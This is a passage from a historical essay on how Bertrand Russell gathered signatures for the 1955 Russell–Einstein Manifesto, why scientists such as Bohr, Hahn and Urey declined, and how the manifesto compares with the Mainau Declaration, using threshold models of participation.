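Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the communist physicist behind the Stockholm Appeal, wrote to Russell on 31 January to propose an international conference of scientists that would prepare a statement. Russell replied that he preferred "a declaration by a small number of eminent men". Joliot-Curie was president of the communist-aligned World Federation of Scientific Workers, and Bone suspects that Russell expected few Western scientists to attend anything it organised. According to Peace Magazine's *Fiftieth Anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, other scientists kept suggesting a conference, and Russell only gradually accepted the idea.

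Russell wanted Joliot-Curie to sign. When the two met in Paris in April, a colleague of Joliot-Curie's heard Russell say that he was an anti-communist and that it was "precisely because you are a Communist that I am anxious to work with you". He hoped to show that people who disagreed about nearly everything else agreed about nuclear war. He thought scientists were the right people to show this because their training let them reason neutrally, "however little they may be neutral emotionally". Russell also risked less than most people by working with a communist, because he had criticised the Soviet regime since 1920 and some of his anti-communist essays had appeared in a series that the British Foreign Office subsidised.

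On 11 February Russell wrote to Einstein, whom he had come to know at Princeton during the war. Einstein liked the plan but pleaded ill health, and told Russell to regard himself as "dictator of the enterprise". He thought people with known political leanings, such as Joliot-Curie, could take part if similar people from the other side balanced them.

Russell made his first draft by writing changes on a typed copy of "Man's Peril". Early in April he went over the text with Eric Burhop, a London physicist and a leader of the federation's British section, whom Joliot-Curie had recommended. Joliot-Curie's intervention led to two large changes. The neutral commission was removed, and a new opening paragraph called on scientists to meet. In the surviving typescript that paragraph is handwritten by someone else, possibly Burhop, with corrections by Russell. The call that led to the Pugwash conferences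 therefore came from the communist side, and Russell had at first resisted it. Opponents of the conferences would surely have used this against them had they known.

The manifesto is also a little more careful than the broadcast. Russell had told listeners that if they failed to put their quarrels aside, nothing lay before them "but universal death", while the manifesto refers to "the risk of universal death".

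### The signatures

On 5 April Russell sent Einstein the draft and a list of the other people he meant to ask. McMaster University gives fifteen names, Bone counts seventeen recipients besides Einstein, and Russell later told the press he thought he had applied to eighteen people. Einstein replied on 11 April. He thanked Russell, said he would gladly sign, and approved the choice of prospective signers.

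Einstein died a week after agreeing to sign the manifesto. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and thought his plan had failed. Einstein's letter agreeing to sign, forwarded from London, was waiting at Russell's hotel in Paris.

Rotblat wrote that Russell began collecting the other signatures after this. But Russell remembered writing to the other scientists before he left for Rome, and the letters support his account, since Lord Adrian, the president of the Royal Society, replied on 12 April. The earliest people to reply could not have known that Einstein had signed. They could see who else Russell was asking, since several objected to names on the list, and for some the list was a reason to refuse. A list of invited people can therefore work as a participation signal before anybody has signed, because each recipient can judge from it who else might sign.

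Only five of the fifteen signed. The others who did so joined by various routes.

| Signatory | Field and country | Nobel Prize by 1955 | On the list of 5 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Born | Physics, Germany | Physics | Yes |
| Percy Bridgman | Physics, United States | Physics | No |
| Albert Einstein | Physics, United States | Physics | Received the list |
| Leopold Infeld | Physics, Poland | None | Yes |
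| Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Physics, France | Chemistry | Yes |
| Hermann Muller | Genetics, United States | Medicine | No |
| Linus Pauling | Chemistry, United States | Chemistry | No |
| Cecil Powell | Physics, Britain | Physics | Yes |
| Joseph Rotblat | Physics, Britain | None | No |
| Bertrand Russell | Philosophy, Britain | Literature | Sent the list |
| Hideki Yukawa | Physics, Japan | Physics | Yes |

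Nine of the eleven signatories were Nobel laureates. Their average age was 62, and Rotblat, at 46, was the youngest. Such people should have had low thresholds for signing, by Granovetter's reasoning about tenured teachers. Pauling's was so low that he offered his signature after hearing of the plan second-hand. He had been speaking out and signing statements for years, so his signature is poor evidence that the manifesto prompted anyone to speak out.

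Rotblat says that political balance mattered more to Russell than Nobel Prizes, but Russell only partly achieved it. The Soviet academicians praised the plan but declined to sign, the Chinese scientist on the list never answered, and Bhabha refused. Infeld, from Warsaw, was the only signatory living in a communist country. Among the Westerners, Joliot-Curie belonged to the Communist Party and Powell was reputed to be a communist. Russell himself was probably the best counterweight to Joliot-Curie, but nobody on the list had comparable standing with Western governments. Muller said this of himself that August when he declined to recruit Americans for the conference, writing that the job needed people whom those in power regarded with favour, such as the physicist Arthur Compton.

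### What they signed

The full text, in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), opens by calling for scientists to assemble in a conference to appraise the dangers of weapons of mass destruction and to discuss a draft resolution. The call takes up one sentence. The signatories named no date, place, host or sponsor, so any reader who liked the idea could offer to supply them.

Next, the signatories ask readers to set aside their political feelings and think of themselves as members of a biological species that nobody wants to see disappear. They promise to avoid any word that would appeal to one group more than another. This gives a communist and an anti-communist something both can sign but adds nothing to a reader's knowledge of the bomb, so it best fits a participation signal. Later the signatories use the same appeal to persuade, writing that the word "mankind" feels vague and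 that people scarcely grasp that they, their children and their grandchildren are in danger.

The manifesto's passage on the danger is the most plainly meant to persuade. It said the public still thought of nuclear war as the destruction of great cities, which it called one of the minor disasters. The world might recover within a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, but fallout was a greater threat. The manifesto reported, on good authority, that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb (about 37 megatons) could by then be built. If it exploded near the ground or under water, radioactive particles would rise into the upper air and sink slowly over an area of unknown size. The manifesto warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

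The Russell–Einstein Manifesto gives little evidence for such a large claim. The signatories name none of their authorities and estimate neither the number of bombs nor the dose of radiation, so readers had to take their word. They admit that no expert calls the worst outcome certain. They also assert that experts' views depend on how much they know and not on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". That would answer the suspicion that experts from one political camp were repeating one another, but the signatories refer only to "our researches" and describe no survey. Physicists who had followed the fallout debate would have found little new in the passage.

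After describing the danger, the signatories call for renouncing war altogether. They argue that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start making them again once a war began. They do not demand an end to nuclear tests, which Russell was still reluctant to press for in 1955, or ask scientists to refuse weapons work. Scientists could respond to the manifesto by attending a conference and subscribing to a resolution.

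The resolution urges governments "to realize, and to acknowledge publicly" that a world war cannot further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. Recent Soviet politics shows why it was right to demand public acknowledgement. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that another world war would destroy world civilisation. His rivals answered with the usual line that only capitalism would perish. The appearance of defeatism weakened him, and he had to resign in February 1955. A leader who admits alone that he cannot win a war may look weak, so governments could all know the truth and still have reason not to make it common knowledge. Russell suggested a way round this in a letter to Einstein that same month, proposing that neutral governments get both sides to agree simultaneously. By July the plan no longer involved neutral governments, and the resolution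 contains no means of getting rival governments to make the acknowledgement at the same time.

### The footnotes

Einstein's death made the text very hard to change, because nobody could ask him to approve a revision. Joliot-Curie accepted this in principle in Paris, but he still got at least one word removed. Russell had written that death would be sudden "only for a fortunate minority", and he deleted "fortunate" after Joliot-Curie objected that to die is not fortunate.

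More objections followed, and shortly before the launch Joliot-Curie wrote that he could not sign after all. He was too ill to travel, so his deputy, Pierre Biquard, came to negotiate with Russell and Burhop, arriving at half past eleven on the night before the press conference. Russell later told Rotblat that Burhop was a staunch Tory compared with Biquard. Some time after midnight they agreed to put the objections in footnotes, which Russell had already thought of doing for one of the Americans, and Biquard signed on Joliot-Curie's behalf.

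Joliot-Curie added the words "as a means of settling differences between States" to the question whether mankind shall renounce war. The addition allowed signatories to still support a revolution or a colonial uprising, which is probably why Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted it. Russell had also written that abolishing war would require limits on national sovereignty. Joliot-Curie added that everyone must agree to the limits and that they must serve everyone's interests. He had good reason to qualify Russell's sentence, because pro-Soviet groups dismissed supporters of world government, including Russell, as stooges of American imperialism.

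Muller's footnote concerns a paragraph that Russell included against his own judgment. Russell had repeatedly opposed the communist demand for a ban on nuclear weapons, but the manifesto welcomes an agreement to renounce them as a first step, within a general reduction of armaments. He told Muller that he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". Muller signed on the understanding that this meant "a concomitant balanced reduction of all armaments". In the disarmament talks, the Western powers wanted balanced reductions, while the Soviet Union wanted each of the great powers to cut its conventional forces by about a third, which would have preserved the Soviet lead in manpower.

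At the launch, Russell called Muller's reservation very small but said that one of Joliot-Curie's two reservations was of some importance. The footnotes may have made the signatures more informative, because they showed that a communist and an American geneticist had each examined the text from his own side and still signed. Burhop wrote to Russell afterwards that the trouble over Joliot-Curie's signature perhaps showed how seriously he took it. The larger compromise was to leave out any discussion of inspection, on which the two blocs had been deadlocked for years, so officials looking for a disarmament policy would have found little in the text to use.

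### Facts for scientists, politics for citizens

Russell believed that scientists' role was to state the facts and leave the political means of avoiding war to others. He told Muller on 23 July that the proposed conference should not discuss those means, because scientists had no special competence in them. In a speech quoted by Nickerson, he said that scientists would fulfil their collective responsibility once they had explained simply what a nuclear war would involve. Anyone who wanted to do more should do it as a citizen. He had approached only scientists partly because their work had unintentionally created the danger. He also told Einstein that a wider group would find it much harder to avoid politics.

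In 1945 Oppenheimer and his colleagues had also said that they had no special competence in political questions, but they advised the government that they saw no alternative to using the bomb. Russell thought one could admit the same limitation and still warn the public very loudly.

The manifesto does not keep to his rule. A physicist can estimate how far fallout spreads, but has no special knowledge of whether governments would break a ban in wartime or whether peace requires limits on sovereignty. Nickerson notes that Russell's advice to scientists can seem contradictory. At the launch, Russell said they had a duty to mount a popular campaign and "persuade the world to avoid war". The rule makes more sense as a way to collect signatures, because people who agree about fallout could sign without agreeing about anything else.

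### Caxton Hall

By June several scientists had not replied, and Russell decided to go ahead without them. He wanted a dramatic launch that would draw attention to the text and to the eminence of the people behind it. The editor of the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, and his colleagues suggested a press conference. They offered to arrange and pay for it if Russell kept their part secret until later, which was an odd condition for a project that had to avoid any suspicion of hidden sponsors.

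Everyone Russell first asked to be chairman refused. He suspected them of cowardice, though he allowed that they might have disliked the theatricality. He then asked Rotblat, who was staying in an Irish village and recalls being told to report to the police station, which had the only telephone. Russell needed someone who could answer technical questions, and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

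The conference took place on Saturday 9 July 1955 in Caxton Hall, Westminster, and lasted two and a half hours. Russell had expected "a damp squib", but so many journalists accepted that the organisers moved it to the largest room in the building. He read out the manifesto and the names, explained how the Bikini bomb worked, and took questions with Rotblat's help. The conference was well suited to signalling participation because reporters from many countries received the same names at the same time, and the story of Einstein's last letter gave them a reason to print the names.

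Russell presented the list more favourably than his correspondence warranted. He said that he had chosen the signatories "solely and only for their scientific eminence", although he had told Joliot-Curie in February that they must not all share the same political outlook. He also said that none of the replies had been unsympathetic, but Bone's reading of the refusals contradicts this.

Russell made a worse mistake about Born, leaving his name off the list and even saying that he had refused. Born had agreed in April but objected to the company of Joliot-Curie and Powell, and Bone thinks Russell mistook the objection for a refusal. Russell announced only eight scientists that day, and added Born and Pauling afterwards. Born forgave him, but the error was embarrassing because the statement depended so heavily on its names.

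### Eaton's offer

Russell told the journalists that the manifesto was only a first step and that he hoped an international congress would follow. Four days later, on 13 July, Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy Canadian-born industrialist, wrote to him from Ohio. Eaton praised the statement and offered to pay, anonymously, for a meeting of "the scientists in your group" at a house he kept for scholars in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Some of Russell's circle suspected a hoax, because British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate. The organisers planned to meet in India instead, and accepted Eaton's offer only after that plan collapsed.

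Eaton's letter is strong evidence that the manifesto helped bring the group together, since he wrote within days of its release and referred to Russell's proposal. He already regularly invited scholars to Pugwash, but the manifesto led him to fund this group.

The manifesto deserves less credit for bringing in the Russians. In June, before the launch, an association of parliamentarians who favoured world government had begun planning a London congress for scientists from East and West. Three members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences attended it in early August, led by Alexander Topchiev, who also led the Soviet group at Pugwash. Russell believed that no Soviet communists had come to a conference in the West since the war. The manifesto may have encouraged them to come, but they were invited separately. The organisers of the 1957 meeting used an agenda that Rotblat and Rabinowitch had already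 worked out, so they did not need the manifesto to decide what to discuss.

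## Why some scientists refused to sign

Ten of the fifteen people on Russell's list of 5 April 1955 did not sign the manifesto. Several wrote to him to explain why, and Nickerson studied their letters in his archive at McMaster University. She quotes eight scientists who refused and groups their explanations under five reasons: a declaration would say nothing new, it would distract from official studies, it would compromise them as impartial scientists, scientists would not agree or governments would not listen, and a declaration would associate them with communists.

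The scientists wrote these letters while deciding whether to sign, but they were being polite to a famous man and may not have given all their reasons. A scientist who feared being called a fellow traveller might well have preferred to write about committees.

### "The perils are now common knowledge"

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of the atom, had worried about an arms race for longer than almost anyone. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill to share nuclear science with other countries to prevent one. According to Rotblat, Churchill was so alarmed that he wanted to intern Bohr. In 1950 Bohr called for openness again in a public letter to the United Nations.

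Bohr therefore looked like a natural signatory. Einstein wrote to him on 2 March 1955 to encourage him to support Russell, according to the Russell Archives' catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 55782* (1994). Three weeks later Bohr told Russell that he could not see what a joint declaration would achieve. "The perils are now common knowledge," he wrote, and asked what relevant new information the declaration could contain.

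Bohr meant that the perils were widely known, which is at most shared knowledge, not common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Even "widely known" may have been an overstatement in March 1955, since Cockcroft's figures on the radioactivity of hydrogen bombs did not appear in Nature until May.

Other scientists also objected that the manifesto told people nothing new. Lord Adrian, a physiologist and president of the Royal Society, wrote that the immediate destruction in a major war with hydrogen bombs would be enough to bring back the dark ages, and that this "doesn't need scientists to point out". Harold Urey, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, told the New York Times in July that everyone already knew what the manifesto said.

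Bohr's question about what new information the manifesto offered is a good objection to it as persuasion, but not as a signal of who was willing to take part. The list of names was new information. A physicist who knew everything about fallout could still learn on 9 July that a French communist and an American geneticist had signed the same text as Einstein. Saying publicly what everyone already knows can also matter, as it does when the boy speaks up in Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes".

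But a signal that others will take part only persuades people who would speak if they expected company, and Bohr does not seem to have been one of them. He held back even though he knew the danger and knew that Einstein supported the plan. He also doubted that a group of scientists could agree on anything "sufficiently constructive". He had his own remedy and may have thought Russell's was a poor one.

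### Official studies and impartial advisers

Several scientists wanted to wait for official work. The US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council had set up committees on the genetic damage that radiation might cause. The United Nations was also preparing a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, to be held in Geneva that August. Bohr worried that Russell's initiative might interfere with the conference, where scientists from many countries would meet for open discussion for the first time. He had long campaigned for openness, so his concern was probably sincere.

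Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist, also expected new information on radiation to come out at Geneva. Alexander Haddow, of the Chester Beatty Research Institute in London, wanted a permanent science council within the United Nations and thought an independent conference would not be worth the effort of organising. Adrian wanted the committees to finish first. He wrote that an international body could then make a statement, even if it "only emphasizes our ignorance".

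Adrian thought the danger from the blasts was too well known to need a statement, since everybody could understand what they would do to cities. He thought the danger from radiation was too uncertain to justify one, because nobody yet knew much about its long-term effects. The second objection was more damaging, because the manifesto's claim that a war might end the human race depended on fallout, where the evidence was thinnest.

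Russell argued for independent action in an August 1956 letter inviting Bohr to the conference that the manifesto had called for. He wrote that official delegates could not speak freely, that official bodies were too slow for such an urgent problem, and that people who represented only their own consciences might reach a larger public. This is a fair answer about Geneva, since a conference on peaceful uses was unlikely to explain what a nuclear war would do. It answers Adrian less well, because waiting for the committees would have given the signatories better numbers.

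Bhabha and Adrian also had a more personal reason for refusing. Bhabha told Russell that a small group in India was informally collecting data on the effects of nuclear weapons, and that committing himself in advance would prejudice its work. He was willing to consider a statement once the group had finished. In June Adrian wrote that he had been unofficially involved with bodies investigating the risks of hydrogen bomb tests and wanted to remain free to act as an "impartial advisor".

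Russell thought that scientists should speak out because their training had made them detached. Adrian and Bhabha feared that by speaking out they would lose that detachment, or at least other people's belief in it. Having more co-signatories does little to protect an adviser in this position, because anyone who signs has taken a side whether nine others sign or ninety, unless so many sign that a signature no longer singles anyone out. E (the expected number of other signatories) may therefore never reach such an adviser's threshold T.

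### Pauli's forecast

The Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli replied on 3 May that he thought it would take moral pressure from a much broader group than scientists to move governments. He also doubted that enough physicists would accept Russell's resolution, because he knew how much their opinions differed.

The second doubt, that other scientists won't sign, can help to make itself true. If ten physicists each decline because they expect the other nine to decline, all ten will be right, even if each would have signed if the others had. A few early signatures can break this deadlock.

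But Pauli may also have been right. He wrote that physicists disagreed, not that they were waiting for each other. The other letters partly support him. The people who wrote them generally accepted that the danger was serious, but they disagreed about whether scientists should make a joint statement and what it should ask for, and a list of names could not have settled that disagreement.

Nor would more physicists have met his first doubt, which called for a campaign beyond science, and Russell had deliberately approached only scientists.

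### The company of communists

Otto Hahn, a German chemist and one of the discoverers of fission, agreed with nearly all of Russell's text, but on 23 April he refused to sign it because Russell's list included communists and people living in the East. He was preparing a similar declaration with Born, and he wrote that appearing alongside these people would make difficulties for him and harm that declaration. Nickerson's English version of the letter refers to the "very small number" of such people, but the German original, which Bone reproduces in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, has "not small". Their number was apparently part of Hahn's objection.

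Urey also objected to the list, but he told Russell that he minded only communists from democracies, not those from communist countries. He compared the matter to the story of Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in the War of Independence. By this standard, Urey would have accepted a Soviet academician as a fellow signatory but not Joliot-Curie, who was French.

Urey's letter is dated 7 July, two days before the press conference that launched the manifesto. Russell had sent him a revised list of names on 22 June, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 56862* (1996), so Urey was objecting to something fairly specific. He asked Russell to reconsider the whole problem "before I agree to sign", which reads more like a condition than a flat refusal, although Russell could hardly have met it in two days.

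The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn wrote that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions and conferences for propaganda, and might do the same with this resolution. He added that the American and Soviet leaders had all declared that they hated war and were working for peace. Another resolution asking them to settle disputes peacefully would therefore have little effect, and would do harm if the East misused it.

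His argument is strong against the half of the resolution that asks for peaceful settlement, because any government could agree to that without giving anything up. It is weaker against the demand that governments publicly acknowledge that a world war could not further their purposes, because Malenkov had weakened his political position at home by saying something close to that.

### Names that count against a list

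The rule E ≥ T treats all names alike, so each additional signatory makes signing easier. Hahn's letter shows that an additional signatory can also make it harder. Granovetter's rioter counted each friend twice. The natural extension is to give every expected name a weight, positive or negative, and to compare the total with the threshold:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≥ T

Suppose a cautious Western physicist will sign only if the other signatories' weights add up to at least 4, using numbers invented for illustration. Six acceptable colleagues at +1 each make 6, so the physicist signs. If two communists at −2 each then join the list, the total falls to 2 and the physicist refuses, although the list has grown from six names to eight and the text is the same.

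Russell could have dropped the communists, but then other people would have refused to sign. A scientist in Warsaw, for example, might also have a threshold of 4 but count each communist as +2 and give the Westerners no weight. He would sign with the list of eight, which scores 4 for him, but not with the list of six, which scores 0. To get both men, Russell would have to keep the communists and add two Westerners acceptable to the cautious physicist, which would bring the physicist's total back up to 4. Einstein had suggested this kind of balancing.

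McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* explains that Russell sought Einstein's approval knowing that other scientists would be more willing to sign something Einstein had endorsed. The early refusals don't test this, because the scientists who refused early did not yet know that Einstein had signed, but Urey was still refusing in July.

Weighing the signatories' names against each other is too simple for a case like Urey's. Hahn feared practical damage, which enough respectable names might have reduced. Siegbahn treated communist support as evidence of how the East would use the text, and more Western names would not have removed that suspicion. Urey disliked Western communists on principle, and someone who feels that way may refuse to sign alongside even one of them, however many other people sign.

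The communist signatures that most put off cautious colleagues also added most to the manifesto's credibility with readers, because agreement between political opponents is better evidence than agreement within one camp. Hahn and Born kept communists out of their Mainau Declaration, while Russell included them and accepted the refusals.

Born received the same list as Hahn and also objected to the communists on it, but he signed anyway. His decision shows that signing depended on how strong a scientist's objections had to be before he refused, as well as on how much weight he gave each one.

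### Muller's advice

The problem came up again on 23 July, within weeks of the launch, when Russell asked Hermann Muller, the American geneticist who had signed the manifesto with a footnote, to organise American participation in the proposed conference. Russell wanted neither communists nor anti-communists to obviously predominate, and he imagined two branches of organisers, one communist and one Western in its sympathies.

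Muller declined on 29 August, explaining that people in the West, especially in the United States, would suspect any scientist who attended a conference with people from communist countries. Westerners would come as individuals, but the public would have to regard the communists as delegates. He therefore advised Russell to recruit as many Westerners as possible whom their own governments trusted, such as Arthur Compton, and ruled himself out.

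Compton had won a Nobel Prize and had sat with Oppenheimer on the panel that endorsed using the bomb in 1945, so critics would have found it hard to call him a communist sympathiser. In the example above, one extra name worth +2 would have been enough to get the cautious physicist to sign after all.

Muller's advice was sensible but hard to follow. Adrian, the president of the Royal Society, was just the sort of person Muller had in mind, but he refused to sign because he wanted to go on advising officials. The people whose names would reassure colleagues most are often the ones with the most trust to lose. They risk less by attending a private meeting than by signing a public statement, so the advice probably suited the conference better than it would have suited the manifesto.

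### How far to believe the letters

The table shows what the eight said in the letters and interviews Nickerson quotes, and whether the other names on the list were an obstacle.

| Scientist | Reasons given | Were the names an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian | Danger already known; committees unfinished; wanted to stay an impartial adviser | Not mentioned |
| Bhabha | Indian study unfinished; Geneva conference coming | Not mentioned |
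| Bohr | Nothing new to say; Geneva conference coming; doubted agreement | Not mentioned; he wrote before the list went out |
| Haddow | Preferred the United Nations; British names unrepresentative; wording | Yes |
| Hahn | Company would harm his own declaration | Yes |
| Pauli | Scientists too divided; governments needed broader pressure | Only how many would join |
| Siegbahn | East misused peace resolutions; governments already professed peace | Partly |
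| Urey | Nothing new; futile; Western communists on the list | Yes |

At least three of the eight cared who else was signing, so the names mattered apart from the arguments. The true number could be higher, because some refusers gave different reasons at different times. Urey told Russell that the list troubled him, but within the same month he gave the New York Times a quite different explanation. Adrian wrote about the committees in April and about his own position as an adviser in June. He also admitted that he had taken a long time to decide and was "not very certain about it".

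The scientists who signed had some of the same worries, so those shared worries cannot by themselves explain why others refused. Hideki Yukawa, the Japanese physicist, wrote in February that he wanted to keep as far as possible from political and ideological conflicts, and Born said he hated publicity.

Nickerson's eight also include nobody from the Soviet Union or China. Rotblat writes only that the Soviet and Chinese scientists did not sign "for various reasons". Russell had tried to recruit the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who did not sign but came to the first Pugwash conference two years later, so he was evidently able to meet Western scientists.

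Letters to other people might be franker than letters to Russell. On 20 April, Bohr wrote to Born about signing the manifesto, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 122413* (2013). The Wellcome Collection's *Correspondence re World Peace, Scientific Responsibility, etc*, a file in Haddow's papers, contains correspondence with Russell and Bohr.

Haddow changed his explanation for refusing more than anyone else. In April his reason was that he preferred the United Nations. On 7 July he wrote that he did not mind writing under his own name but was much less sure about a joint signature, and would feel out of place unless the British signatories were "more generally representative of science". Nickerson suspects that Powell and Rotblat were too radical for him, though Haddow did not say so. The other names made him less willing to sign jointly than to write alone, even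 though a joint signature is supposed to be safer.

Haddow wrote to Russell again on 10 July, the day after the press conference. He congratulated Russell on his courage and recalled his warning that Haddow would be sorry if he did not sign. "In many ways you are right," he admitted. He had hesitated because he could not agree with every word of the text, and he now wondered whether he had failed in his duty. A footnote might have dealt with his objection to the wording, as footnotes did for Muller and Joliot-Curie.

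Nothing about the hydrogen bomb had changed in those three days, so Haddow's regret probably didn't come from being persuaded of the danger. He had watched other people take the risk he had declined, which is how a participation signal should work. But he also wrote that he stood by his decision "for many reasons", and regret is easy to express when congratulating someone on a success.

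## The Mainau Declaration and the Göttingen pledge

Max Born contributed to both warnings that appeared in July 1955. Eleven days after he first wrote to Russell, he described to Otto Hahn the idea of a statement by Nobel laureates. Hahn was by then president of the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading research organisation, and had recently changed his mind about such appeals. *Otto Hahn and the Declarations of Mainau and Göttingen* (2002), a study by the historian Horst Kant that draws on Hahn's papers, quotes a letter of November 1953 in which Hahn called protests useless because politics was stronger. By January 1955 people kept writing to ask him why science was silent about nuclear war, and he drafted an article in reply.

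A question about scientists' freedom to speak soon led Hahn to broadcast the article. In October 1954 the Western powers had signed treaties in Paris that would bring West Germany into NATO and give it an army again. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who advised him on nuclear questions, not to discuss them publicly until the treaties were ratified. Hinrich Kopf, the Social Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, then visited Hahn to ask whether German researchers were still free to say what they thought. Hahn offered him the article as proof, and read it on the radio on 13 February 1955. He ended with the hope that a joint appeal by all responsible scientists would bring the leaders of both blocs to the negotiating table. Born wrote to him that evening that somebody should organise such an appeal, as a "mass attack" by leading scientists.

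German physicists also had a reason unrelated to fallout for issuing the warning. Allied law had banned most applied nuclear research in Germany, and experimental reactor work became legal again only in 1955. Kant thinks the physicists realised that they would get back to it more easily if they made clear that they wanted only peaceful research. The warning may still have been perfectly sincere.

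Born wrote the first version of the appeal, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote the final one, asking Hahn never to mention his name in connection with it. In May Weizsäcker told Born that they must bring a nearly finished text to the meeting, because large groups cannot write one. According to a short exhibit text on Google Arts & Culture, Albert Schweitzer's visit to Lindau in 1954 inspired Heisenberg to take the initiative, and the laureates drafted the appeal together. Hahn's letters contradict this account.

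### Why there were two statements

Hahn would not join Russell because he feared being associated with communists. He turned instead to a separate statement at the annual meeting of Nobel laureates at Lindau, on Lake Constance. Allowing only science laureates to sign would give the statement more political weight, and Hahn hoped it would also protect it from communist influence. The rule alone was not enough, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Cecil Powell both had Nobel Prizes, so the organisers left them off the first list of people to ask.

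Nickerson discovered in Born's letters that Leopold Infeld, who lived in Warsaw and signed Russell's manifesto, had advised restricting the statement to non-communist scholars in the West. In March Born told Russell that coordinating the two efforts would be better, but got no answer. In April, after reading Russell's draft, Born wrote that he and Hahn considered their plan "sufficiently different" and suggested going ahead with both. He told Hahn that signing Russell's text would do no harm and that Russell and Einstein would resent a refusal.

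The two warnings appeared within a week of each other because Born connected them from the start and the Lindau meeting ran from 11 to 15 July. The Lindau organisers had their text before Russell's press conference, so they were not following his example. But the two statements are not independent judgements, so they do not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

Weizsäcker had feared in April that the Lindau appeal would come too late to make much impression. On 12 July Hahn saw Russell's manifesto in the newspapers and noted that it was roughly the same as the Lindau appeal, but with a "one-sided left-wing tendency". He had spent the previous afternoon in long discussions with the sixteen laureates at Lindau, and the biochemist Fritz Lipmann was the last to give in. Archivportal-D's *Mainauer Kundgebung (Mainau Statement)*, the catalogue record of the signed original, lists all sixteen.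 Arthur Compton and Hideki Yukawa added their names from elsewhere, bringing the total to eighteen. Count Lennart Bernadotte, the patron of the meetings, had suggested announcing the statement on Mainau, his island in Lake Constance.

Compton is the most interesting name on the list because the Mainau organisers had his signature six weeks before Hermann Muller cited him to Russell as the type of person to recruit.

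### What the two texts ask for

The Mainau Declaration is about 250 words long in English. Its signatories introduce themselves as scientists of different countries, creeds and "political persuasions", although the organisers had kept communists out. The declaration warns that radioactivity could wipe out whole peoples, a more cautious claim than Russell's that a war might end the human race.

Russell had originally wanted neutral governments to bring the two blocs together, but he dropped the idea before publishing. The Mainau Declaration mentions neutral countries only as victims, which may die along with the countries at war. This was a good point to make to Swiss or Swedish readers who hoped to stay out of the next war, because fallout crosses borders.

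The two texts differ most on deterrence, the idea that fear of nuclear weapons prevents war. The manifesto treats fear only as a source of danger. The Mainau Declaration concedes that "perhaps peace is being preserved precisely by the fear of these weapons", but calls it a delusion to think that fear can prevent war for long, since fear and tension have often caused wars. The signatories also doubt that small wars will stay conventional, because no nation in extreme danger will deny itself any weapon it can make.

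The concession made the text easier for NATO supporters to sign, since they could believe that the bomb was keeping the Russians out and still agree that this could not last. The signatories then conclude that all nations must decide to renounce force as a last resort, or "they will cease to exist". But if a nation in extreme danger will use any weapon available, it will presumably also break a promise not to use force. Russell had the same difficulty, and neither text explains how governments could come to trust such a promise.

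The Mainau Declaration also asked only governments to act. Russell's manifesto called on scientists to meet and to subscribe to a resolution, so a reader could offer to attend or, like Cyrus Eaton, to pay for the meeting. A chemist or rich industrialist who agreed with the Mainau Declaration could at most ask to add his name. The declaration could persuade people or show them who was willing to speak out, but it did little or nothing to bring people together in 1955.

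### From 18 signatures to 52

Hahn then sent the declaration to the other science laureates, and within a year 52 had signed, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Kant gives the total as 51, but his list contains 52 names.

This growth in signatures is not enough to show a cascade, in which each new name encouraged the next. The first eighteen signatories were mostly the people who happened to be at Lindau, and Hahn had held back from inviting more Germans because he did not want them to predominate. In mid-September he had still not sent the text to everyone, so the rising total may only reflect when invitations arrived. To demonstrate a cascade, a historian would need the date of each signature, the list each person had seen, and the number of laureates who said no or never replied.

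Adrian, Pauli and Urey all signed the Mainau Declaration after refusing to sign Russell's manifesto. All three already accepted that the danger was serious, so they probably did not change their minds simply because they had learned something new about the bomb. Adrian had written that he wanted to stay free of commitments, and Pauli had written that physicists would not agree, yet both signed a joint statement within about a year. The terms of participation evidently mattered, but it is harder to say which ones, because the Mainau text was milder, its first signatories were more respectable, and relations between the blocs had improved after the Geneva summit of July 1955.

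The final list also contains Russell and the seven other living laureates who had signed his manifesto, including Joliot-Curie and Powell. Urey, who had objected to Western communists on Russell's list, therefore appears alongside them on this one. Gustav Hertz, who worked in Leipzig in communist East Germany, signed in November 1955. In 1956 Hahn tried hard to bring Joliot-Curie to Lindau.

The order of signing may explain how this was possible. The cautious physicist from the earlier example would refuse to join a list of six acceptable colleagues and two communists. He would sign if he saw only the six colleagues, and if the communists joined later, he would have to withdraw publicly to avoid being listed with them, which most people will not do. There is no evidence that Hahn planned it this way, and the dates that would show whether Urey signed before Joliot-Curie are missing.

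### Was it better to have two?

Eleven people signed the manifesto and eighteen signed the declaration at Mainau in July. Born, Muller and Yukawa signed both, so the two statements together had 26 signatories. A single text would probably have had fewer, because Hahn would not sign beside Joliot-Curie and Russell did not want a list without Joliot-Curie.

However, anyone who compared the lists could see that the experts had not all signed together. This weakened the most persuasive feature of Russell's plan, agreement between political opponents, because his list lacked the most respected scientists in West Germany and Hahn's had no communists. Three men signed both statements, which reduced the damage a little. The West German physical societies also helped by welcoming both statements in a resolution that September, although they credited the manifesto to Russell and nine others and apparently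 forgot Born, as Russell had.

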